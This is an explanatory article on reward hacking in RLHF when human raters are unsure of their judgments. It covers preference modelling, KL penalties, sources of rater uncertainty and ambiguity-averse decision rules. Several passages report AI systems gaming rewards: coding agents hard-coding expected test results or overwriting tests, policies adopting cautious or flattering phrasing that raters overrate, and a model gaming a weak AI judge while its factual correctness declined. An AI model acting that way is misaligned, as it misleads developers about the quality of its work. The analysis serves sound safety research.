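# Reward gaming when human raters are uncertain about their own judgments

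## How human ratings become rewards, and what gaming and ambiguity mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it when they cannot write a rule for what makes an answer good. People compare a sample of answers, a statistical model predicts how people would rate other answers, and training pushes the system towards answers with high predicted ratings. Reward gaming, which most of the technical literature calls reward hacking, happens when the predicted ratings rise but the answers don't improve.

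Human raters are often unsure of their own judgments. A rater may not know whether a proof is sound, or how she would score a type of answer she has never seen. To ask precisely whether this uncertainty makes gaming worthwhile, we need some terms from machine learning, decision theory and the economics of contracts.

### From a comparison to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models' answers. Someone asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

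The rater's choice records only which answer she preferred. She may have chosen based on the facts, since Zuma had left office in 2018, but she may equally have liked the fuller sentence or the note of caution.

To turn many such choices into numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

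The prompt is $x$, the answer the rater preferred (the winner) is $y_w$, and the answer she rejected (the loser) is $y_l$. $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, is a number for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference $z$ between two rewards into a probability. The constant $e$ is about 2.718. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3.

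Developers then look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $i$ indexes them, and $\arg\max_r$ selects the function $r$ that maximizes the sum. The resulting function, $\hat r$, is the reward model. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues point out, the comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

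This formula can represent a rater's doubt only as a small difference in reward. Suppose raters split evenly over two answers. They may have understood both and found them equally good, or they may have been unable to judge them and picked at random. The recorded choices are the same in either case, so the fitted reward is too.

The last step trains the policy, which is the system itself seen as a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, gives the usual objective, which with the average over prompts written out is:

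$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from the training set $\mathcal D$ and answers drawn from the policy, and the dot in $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for all possible answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting point, typically the system after it has learned from human-written demonstrations. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The weight $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Developers add the penalty because the reward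 model is imperfect, and without it training may push the policy towards answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

How much protection the penalty gives can be worked out, because the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its predicted reward (the sign $\propto$ means "proportional to"). Suppose the reward model overrates a cautious closing sentence by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of an answer with that sentence over an otherwise equal answer without it then rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the penalty still cannot distinguish errors in the reward from real merits, so it can only slow the exploitation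 of errors.

### What counts as gaming

The quality that the developers wanted the reward to measure is $r^*(x,y)$. Reward gaming is a change in the policy that raises the average of $\hat r$ without raising the average of $r^*$.

Some formal definitions require a fall in quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that this almost never holds. If a policy may choose its answers at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the existence of a wrongly ranked pair of policies does not determine whether training will produce a good or bad policy. *Correlated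 Proxies* (2024) instead compares the outcome of training with a base policy. In its traffic example, a controller rewarded for average speed has autonomous cars block the on-ramps of a highway. Highway traffic flows freely, but the cars on the ramp stand still, and the result is worse than ordinary human driving. The broader definition, which requires only that quality fail to rise, also covers an answer padded with harmless sentences that raters happen to like.

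Many writers also use "reward hacking" for a system that cheats on a task stated in its prompt, for example by overwriting the tests its code has to pass. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post from March 2026, calls this task gaming and distinguishes it from exploiting a flawed training reward. The two often occur together, but a system can cheat on a task without having learned to from a flawed reward, and flattery learned from a flawed reward involves no cheating on a stated task. Uncertain raters directly affect the training reward, so the relevant sense of gaming here is the exploitation of that reward.

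The South African example helps distinguish gaming from ordinary error. Flan-T5-XXL gave an outdated fact by mistake, and the rater preferred the other answer. Now suppose that training on many such choices leads a policy to end every answer with advice to check a recent source, even when the question is about the boiling point of water. If reward goes up and the answers become no more useful, that is gaming. Raters make mistakes too. Their random errors add noise, which averages out with more ratings. But when many raters err in the same direction, for instance by mistaking a cautious tone for accuracy, the policy can gain reward by adopting that tone.

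A change of taste is a different case, because $r^*$ itself changes. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote work, which many people once thought unprofessional and now accept. A model trained mainly on older text could repeat the old view. The reward may have matched $r^*$ exactly when the raters gave their scores. Having raters rescore a set of old answers can help distinguish a change of taste from gaming. If the scores change, the standard has probably changed. If they stay the same, but slower and more expert inspection lowers the scores of only the new answers, gaming is more likely. This test is harder to interpret when raters are uncertain, because they may score the same answer differently on two days without any change of taste.

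OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how goblins became common in ChatGPT's metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward used to encourage that personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, which OpenAI attributes partly to developers reusing the system's own answers as later training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

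OpenAI does not call this reward hacking, but Rogero (2026) does in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The case fits the definition above if the creatures did not make answers more playful in the way OpenAI wanted. It is weaker evidence about raters, because OpenAI does not say whether people or another model supplied the judgments behind the reward, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone was unsure of them.

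### People, AI judges and automatic checks

Human ratings supply only part of the reward in current training. For mathematics and code, developers use programs that compare the final answer with a known solution or run tests on the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable by program wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time, whereas a fitted reward model has flaws that the policy can exploit. Programs can have exploitable flaws too. Rogero describes coding agents that hard-code the expected test results.

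Such checks mostly don't work for medical questions, creative writing and general helpfulness. Developers have traditionally used reward models fitted to human preferences for these tasks, but AI judges are now taking over some of the work. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model assesses each explicit criterion in a rubric and the verdicts are combined into one reward. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify and dropped the conventional reward model for the others. For those, the model in training judges its own work using rubrics, and DeepSeek reports that a minimal set of human annotations was enough. This is one company's account, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites several recent technical reports as signs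 that rubrics, AI judges and programs all have a practical role in large-scale training.

AI judges can be gamed too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the data company Scale AI that trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, awarding the reward. At regular intervals, the researchers had three stronger models check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The share of these criteria that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Even with the stronger judge, though, judges who had no rubric preferred the model's answers from before training, and factual correctness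 was among the qualities that had declined.

AI judges still depend on human raters. The reference judges in that experiment agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. This is a sensible standard, but where the graders are unsure, nobody can show that the AI judge is right. And if a developer uses fewer human annotations and lets a model generalise from them, each doubtful annotation presumably affects more of the model's judgments.

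### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known (as with a fair die), from ambiguity, where they are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, argued in 1961 that people treat the two differently, using examples of bets on balls drawn from urns.

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A player names a colour, picks an urn and draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture whether they bet on red or on black.

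No single probability can account for this. Let $p$ be the player's probability of drawing red from the undisclosed mixture. Preferring the 50–50 urn for a bet on red implies $p < 1/2$, but preferring it for a bet on black implies $1-p < 1/2$, so $p > 1/2$. The player is avoiding the unknown odds themselves, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Theorists have several formal models of it, including one that values each bet by its worst case.

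Raters can face either risk or ambiguity. An editor who has scored thousands of news summaries may know that she gives a certain type a 4 half the time and a 2 the other half. She faces risk, because she knows her evaluation distribution, meaning the probabilities with which she would give each score to answers of that kind. If she is shown a proof in a branch of mathematics she never studied, she may have no idea how likely she is to give it a 4, and she then faces ambiguity. She will not necessarily give the proof a lower score as a result. Ellsberg's players were choosing between bets for money, while a rater reports a judgment. Whether the same aversion to ambiguity appears in her scores depends on what she thinks a score means and what consequences it has for her.

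### Principals, agents and contracts

Economists have long modeled work done for someone else as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The agent's hidden action is the part of the work that the principal cannot observe, such as how much care the agent takes. A contract is the rule that turns the results the principal can observe into pay or reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) retells an example from the economics literature about a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. Repairs are easier to measure than the honesty of a diagnosis, so the mechanics start selling customers repairs they do not need.

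Stańczak and colleagues apply the principal-agent model to language models, with the developer or user as the principal and the language model as the agent. The principal sees the answer but not how the agent produced it. For example, a sentence naming Cyril Ramaphosa looks the same whether the agent had solid grounds for it or guessed. No reward rule can cover every case in advance either, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

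The comparison is limited because a mechanic has interests of her own before anyone hires her and can turn the job down. An AI system gets its goal from its designers, so in principle, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe, there is no conflict of interest between them. A conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what people value. Results in contract theory that depend on the agent's freedom to walk away therefore have no obvious counterpart in training, but they may well apply to the raters, who are also agents. A company pays them and sees their scores, but not how carefully they read. Their pay and the policy's reward are separate contracts, and improving one does not fix problems with the other.

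### Whose uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" can refer to the rater, the reward model or the policy, and papers switch freely between these meanings. A rater is uncertain when she does not know how good an answer is or how she would score it. A reward model is uncertain when its data do not determine the reward of an answer, usually because few comparisons covered anything similar. A policy is uncertain when it lacks information about the world or about the reward its answer will earn.

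Raters can be certain where the reward model is uncertain. A lawyer may have firm views on contract drafts, for example, while the training data contain none. Conversely, if thousands of hesitant raters choose the more confident of two answers 73% of the time, the reward model can precisely estimate the difference in reward as 1, even though hardly any of the raters were sure of their choice. A method that lowers predicted rewards where the reward model is uncertain, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), may have no effect in the second case.

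The policy's training objective includes the average predicted reward but not its spread, so training treats two answers alike if they start out equally likely and have the same average reward, even when the reward for one is more uncertain. A theorem about agents who dislike risk or ambiguity therefore does not describe such a policy unless someone changes the objective or shows that the trained system behaves that way. Similarly, an experiment in which people avoid unknown odds is evidence about raters, and applying its results to reward models or policies requires further argument.

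Once the parties are kept separate, the problem reduces to two questions. Does rater uncertainty reward gaming, so that a policy gains more by looking good when its raters are unsure than when they are sure? If so, can a different contract for either the policy or the raters reduce that gain?

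## What raters can be uncertain about

Suppose an AI system reviews a proposed change to forty files in a large program. It leaves twelve comments, one of which warns that two users' sessions could get mixed up. A software developer working as a rater gives the whole review a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but she isn't sure of that score. Her doubt can have several causes, and collecting more ratings, the usual remedy for noisy data, helps with only some of them.

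### The evaluation distribution

The rater's evaluation distribution gives the probability $q(s\mid k)$ that she assigns score $s$ to an answer of kind $k$, here a long code review:

$$q(s\mid k)=\sum_{a} P(a\mid k)\,p(s\mid a)$$

$P(a\mid k)$ is the probability that the next review she sees is review $a$, and $p(s\mid a)$ is the probability that she would give that review score $s$ if she judged it afresh. The formula therefore covers both reviews still to come and repeated judgments of the same review.

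A wide distribution does not prove that a rater is unsure. One rater may give half of all reviews a 4 and half a 2 because half of them are good and she can tell which. Another may produce the same totals because she can't tell, and scores the same review differently from day to day. The variance of the scores separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s\mid k)=\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid a)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid a]\big)$$

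The left side is 1 for both raters, but it comes entirely from the last term (the differences between reviews) for the discerning rater and entirely from the middle term (her inconsistency about a single review) for the other. A rater whose scores have a narrow distribution can still be wrong. If she always gives a 4 to reviews that warn of nonexistent bugs, her scores for those reviews have no spread.

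The rater's uncertainty is called risk if she knows her evaluation distribution, and ambiguity if she can only narrow it down to a set of possible distributions.

### Five sources of uncertainty

**Random inconsistency.** The rater might give the same review a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday because she was tired. A rater who has done the job for years may know how much her scores vary, so this is normally risk (uncertainty with known probabilities). Averaging more ratings also reduces it, because the variance of an average of $n$ independent scores is $1/n$ of the variance of one score.

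*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. Participants chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better. That gap is plausible, but with only 75 comparisons from ten people, it could be due to chance.

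In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In 136 of 683 cases in PRISM, the same person scored two near-identical items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 comparisons between prompts with the same meaning. One annotator rated a request for help defeating a reactor's safety system 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

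Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that such errors average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

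**Unobserved facts.** The rater may not know whether the sessions can get mixed up. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives code as an example of work that people cannot fully judge by reading, because they cannot tell whether or how it will run. The rater faces risk if she knows that seven in ten such warnings prove correct, and ambiguity if the warning comes from a new system with no track record. Running the code might show whether the sessions get mixed up, but more ratings from people who read the same text would not.

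**Unclear standards.** Raters may have instructions to reward "useful" code reviews but no guidance on whether a review with eleven sensible suggestions is useful if it misses the worst bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes, each with one known defect. AI judges classed 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A rater's opinion of this reviewer would depend on whether they counted good comments or looked for the known defect.

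Raters can be uncertain about which reading of the instructions the developer intended. This uncertainty is usually ambiguity, since the rater has no frequencies from which to estimate how likely each reading is. More ratings under the same instructions won't help, but better instructions might. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators judged whether 30 outputs kept to the scope of the task. One marked a single output "Below Target" and another marked 13, which the study attributes to how they read the rubric. A single rater can also switch between readings. In PRISM, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

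**Disagreement between raters.** Two raters may give the same review different scores even if both are sure of their judgments. The AI developer is then uncertain about which rater will score the next review. This uncertainty is risk, meaning that its probabilities are known, if the developer knows the mix of opinions among the raters. Hiring more raters lets the developer estimate this mix more precisely but doesn't make the raters agree.

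Raters disagree considerably about code reviews. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers independently label 60 comments from one AI reviewer. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisits 14 studies in which people labeled texts. In half of them, the labelers' reliability was 0.4 or lower, where 0 means no better than chance. But some tasks produce almost no disagreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967.

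How much raters agree depends on the criterion, even when the raters and answers stay the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale. The correlation between annotators was 0.69 when they judged form and 0.45 when they judged meaning. If this holds for ratings of quality, raters will give a clearer signal about how a code review looks than about whether its content is good.

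These statistics aren't interchangeable. A correlation, for example, ignores whether one rater is consistently harsher than another. High reliability also says nothing about errors that all the raters share. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55, while averaged ratings were acceptable. The standard formula for averaging shows why. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $m$ ratings has reliability

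$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five ratings reach 0.83. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

**Answers unlike any rated before.** Suppose the system's next review contains a formal proof that the sessions cannot get mixed up, and the rater has never scored a review with a proof. She faces ambiguity, and her thousands of scores for ordinary reviews may be a poor guide. Rating more reviews with proofs would help, but during training the policy may start producing another new kind of review before she has seen many of them.

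She may not even have a settled standard to discover. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research suggesting that, when asked for a preference, people often construct one from whatever considerations come to mind. The rater's first few scores for reviews with proofs could then shape her later ones, so her evaluation distribution would change while the developer was trying to measure it.

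### Values behind mistaken beliefs

When raters don't observe all the relevant facts, their scores may be noisy, and a developer may also misread what they value. Lang and Forré (2025) describe this second problem using a "human belief model" in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

The model starts from features that the rater cares about. In their code example, the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. For a piece of code $\xi$, let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be the strength with which feature $\omega$ is actually present, and let $R_\omega$ be how much the rater likes or dislikes that feature. The true value of the code to her is

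$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega$$

The rater may not know these strengths. From her observation $o$, she forms beliefs $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ about how strongly each feature is present, and her feedback is

$$G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Her values $R_\omega$ are the same in both formulas. Only the features differ, between what the system did and what she thinks it did.

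Suppose the rater values the four features at −5, −2, 1 and 3. Valid code with one vulnerability has the features (1, 0, 0, 1), so it is worth −2 to her. If she misses the vulnerability, she believes the features are (0, 0, 0, 1) and scores the code 3. Standard training would then reward the vulnerable code. A developer who knew what she believed could instead conclude that she values valid code at 3.

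Lang and Forré ask how much of $R$ such a developer could recover. In their example, the rater sees four pieces of code. The scores follow from the values above:

| What the rater believes (vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity, validity) | Her score |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1), but the code has a vulnerability | 3 |

The bottom row shows that validity is worth 3. Subtracting 3 from the scores in the top two rows gives −2 for a syntax error and 1 for simplicity. But the rater believes that none of the code has a vulnerability, so her value for vulnerabilities is multiplied by zero in every row. Her scores would be the same whether that value was −5, 0 or 5, so a developer could conclude that she likes vulnerabilities without contradicting her feedback.

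More generally, what remains undetermined is every change to the rater's values that leaves all her feedback the same but alters the true value of some possible answer. If $\mathcal E$ is the matrix that turns values into feedback and $\Lambda$ is the matrix that turns values into true worth, the remainder is

$$\{\Lambda v : \mathcal E v = 0,\; v\in\mathcal V\}$$

where $\mathcal V$ contains the values that prior knowledge allows. Lang and Forré call this remainder the "ambiguity", which is a different use of the word from unknown probabilities.

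One more piece of code can remove the developer's uncertainty. Suppose the rater notices a vulnerability in valid code and scores the code −2. Subtracting the 3 she gives for validity leaves −5 for the vulnerability. The developer now knows all her values, even though she still misjudges the code in the bottom row.

The method is demanding because the developer has to know the relevant features and what the rater believes about each piece of code. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of her beliefs can be enough, and they suggest building one from large pretrained AI models, but their results are theoretical. Their model also represents each belief as a single number. A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious vulnerability could get the same number as one who is certain there is a vulnerability half as serious. A single number can represent risk by averaging over the possibilities,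 but it can't represent a rater who doesn't know the odds.

### What a recorded preference leaves out

Developers lose more information when they record a choice between two answers. Suppose the rater would prefer review A to review B in 51 out of 100 fresh judgments, and review C to review D in 99 out of 100. If she judges each pair once and picks A and C, the records show which reviews she preferred but not how consistently she would prefer them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice probability $p$ corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. The difference is 0.04 between A and B and 4.6 between C and D, about 115 times as large.

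Enough data can restore the difference in some cases. If the rater judges afresh each time and the dataset contains many similar pairs, her choices will split nearly evenly and the reward model will fit a small difference in reward. For a single pair, reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 9,600 choices. If the rater always picks the answer she leans towards, or if the developer keeps only the majority choice, more data won't help, because a 51–49 pair produces the same label every time and training keeps pushing the two rewards apart.

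*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes more detailed labels, such as "70% for A", which developers can estimate by averaging several yes-or-no votes. But Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, that almost everyone reduces comparisons to one chosen and one rejected answer before training, even when raters used a graded scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discards weak preferences, training and testing the model on only the 291 of 821 usable judgments in which people found one answer much better.

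The rating scale can lose information before anyone processes the data. Lambert notes that the eight-point scale for early versions of Claude had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer. Suppose that 40% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% can't separate them. If the undecided raters pick at random, the data will show 60% for A and 40% for B, just as if every rater had a definite preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing choices causes significant errors in a reward model's estimates of preference strength.

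The strength of a preference matters whenever a policy has to choose between options with uncertain results. Suppose one way of answering gives an excellent result 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, while another always gives a decent result. If excellent beats decent by 0.04 and decent beats bad by 4.6, the first way is worth 0.42 less than the second on average. If the two differences are swapped, it is worth 4.1 more. The order of the three results is the same in both cases, so labels that record only the order are not enough to tell which way of answering is better.

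Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to recover preference strength from other clues, such as response time. People often choose faster when their preference is strong. Because some people are faster than others, the method can limit comparisons to response times from the same annotator. In tests on artificial data, it matched the performance of a standard reward model with 61% to 83% of the training examples. The response times were simulated, so the tests show that the method can use such a signal but don't show whether real raters' response times contain a good one.

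### Disagreement is not the same as doubt

Kaufmann and colleagues also use agreement between raters as a clue to strength. Disagreement does not necessarily mean that individual raters were unsure, though *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) comes close to reading it that way. Five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI judge matched the winning label more often where people agreed more. The paper concludes from this that disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty and a useful signal of uncertainty.

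Part of this result follows from arithmetic. When the winning label has only two of five votes, another five people might well have picked a different one, so any judge would match the winning label less often. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* has better evidence that some items are harder, because AI models also disagree more with one another on texts that divide people. It attributes much of the disagreement to unclear texts or instructions. Even so, coders might disagree because a text has two clear readings, and each coder might be confident in her own.

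A simple calculation shows why votes alone can't settle the matter. Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ prefers A when she judges a pair afresh, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all raters. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_i(p_i)$$

The left side is the variance of a vote from a randomly chosen rater. The next term is the raters' own inconsistency, and the last is how much the raters differ from one another. Suppose every rater on one panel is torn, with $p_i=0.5$, while on another panel half the raters have $p_i=0.99$ and the other half have $p_i=0.01$. Both panels split evenly and have a total variance of 0.25. On the torn panel, all of the variance comes from the raters' own inconsistency. On the divided panel, inconsistency accounts for only 0.01 and differences between raters for the other 0.24. Two torn raters agree half the time, but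 two raters from opposite halves of the divided panel agree only about 2% of the time.

A developer has to ask the same people again to tell the panels apart. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* showed annotators some pairs a second time with the answers in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point, although different annotators' ratings of meaning correlated only modestly. These raters look more like the divided panel, though one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale.

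Repeat ratings can still miss doubt about facts. Two raters who can't tell whether the sessions get mixed up may both give the review a 4 because the warning is detailed and sounds expert, and a week later each would probably give the same score again. Asking them how sure they are might reveal the doubt.

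## How an ambiguity-averse rater scores answers

Suppose a rater has scored thousands of ordinary code reviews but never one with a formal proof, and she has to choose between one of each. Answer A is an ordinary review, and she knows from experience that 55% of those are good. Answer B contains a proof, and she can only say that between 40% and 90% of reviews like it are good.

The midpoint of that range is 65%, so a rater who went by the midpoint would choose B, but one who dislikes unknown odds might choose A. Three widely used models of choice under ambiguity formalize this dislike.

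All three treat the choice as a bet. Here the rater gains 1 if the answer she chooses is good and 0 if it is bad. Let $u(f)$ be her gain from option $f$, $\pi$ a probability distribution, and $\Pi$ her ambiguity set, which contains every distribution she considers possible. The chance that the answer is good is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]$, which is 0.55 for A and anything from 0.4 to 0.9 for B, depending on $\pi$. A rater who thinks her job is only to report her best estimate could still give B a 65% chance of being good, even if she dislikes unknown odds.

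### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, studied a decision maker who values each option by its worst case:

$$V(f)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]$$

The rater values A at 0.55, because its probability is known, and B at 0.40. The rater chooses A, and would still choose it if the top of B's range were 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from assumptions about preferences. Most are standard, such as that the decision maker can rank any two options and that her rankings are transitive. Two others are specific to the model. Under "certainty independence", her preference between two options stays the same if each has the same chance of being replaced by the same sure result. Under "uncertainty aversion", if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example,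 a player who is indifferent between betting on red and on black in Ellsberg's undisclosed urn would be at least as happy to let a coin pick the colour, since her chance of winning would then be exactly 50%. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy all the assumptions if and only if she chooses as if by the maxmin rule with some set of probabilities.

That set may reflect her caution as well as her evidence. She may use the range from 40% to 90% because her evidence is that poor, or because she has better evidence but is very cautious about it.

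### Weighing the worst case against the best

A less extreme rule, which dates back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, averages the worst and best cases, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the worst:

$$V(f)=\alpha\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]+(1-\alpha)\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]$$

B is now worth $0.4\alpha+0.9(1-\alpha)=0.9-0.5\alpha$. That equals A's 0.55 when $\alpha=0.7$, so the rater chooses A if $\alpha$ is above 0.7 and B if it is below. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, she puts more weight on the bad case than on the good one and still chooses B, so choosing B doesn't show that she is indifferent to ambiguity.

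Her choices also can't fully reveal $\alpha$. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, worked out which combinations of weight and ambiguity set produce identical preferences. A rater with $\alpha=0.8$ and a range from 0.4 to 0.9 values B at 0.5. So does a rater with $\alpha=1$ and a range from 0.5 to 0.8. Both also value a bet that B is bad at 0.2, so no choice between such bets can tell them apart. The first rater sees more ambiguity but dislikes it less than the second, who considers only the worst case.

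Frick and colleagues solve this by observing which comparisons the person finds uncontroversial, as well as what she chooses when she has to. Suppose a third answer has a known 45% chance of being good. The rater whose range for B starts at 0.5 would call B clearly better, while the one whose range starts at 0.4 would not. A rating form could collect this information with a box marked "clear" or "unclear" beside each choice.

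The weighted rule also has weaker foundations than maxmin. *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato and Marinacci, 2004) gives axioms for a special case, but Frick and colleagues point out that when there are finitely many states, that case allows only the extremes, $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$.

### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, which *Econometrica* published in 2005, assume that the decision maker can say how plausible she finds each probability in her set. If $\mu$ stands for these weights, the value of an option is

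$$V(f)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\big)\big]$$

The function $\phi$ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If $\phi$ is a straight line, she ranks options by their average chance and chooses B. If it flattens as it rises, a drop in B's chance from 65% to 40% matters more to her than a rise from 65% to 90%.

A convenient choice is $\phi(x)=-\tfrac{1}{\theta}e^{-\theta x}$, where a higher coefficient $\theta$ means more aversion. Suppose she gives equal weight to the two ends of B's range, 0.4 and 0.9. The known chance that she would find exactly as attractive as B is then

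$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{-0.4\,\theta}+\tfrac12 e^{-0.9\,\theta}\right)$$

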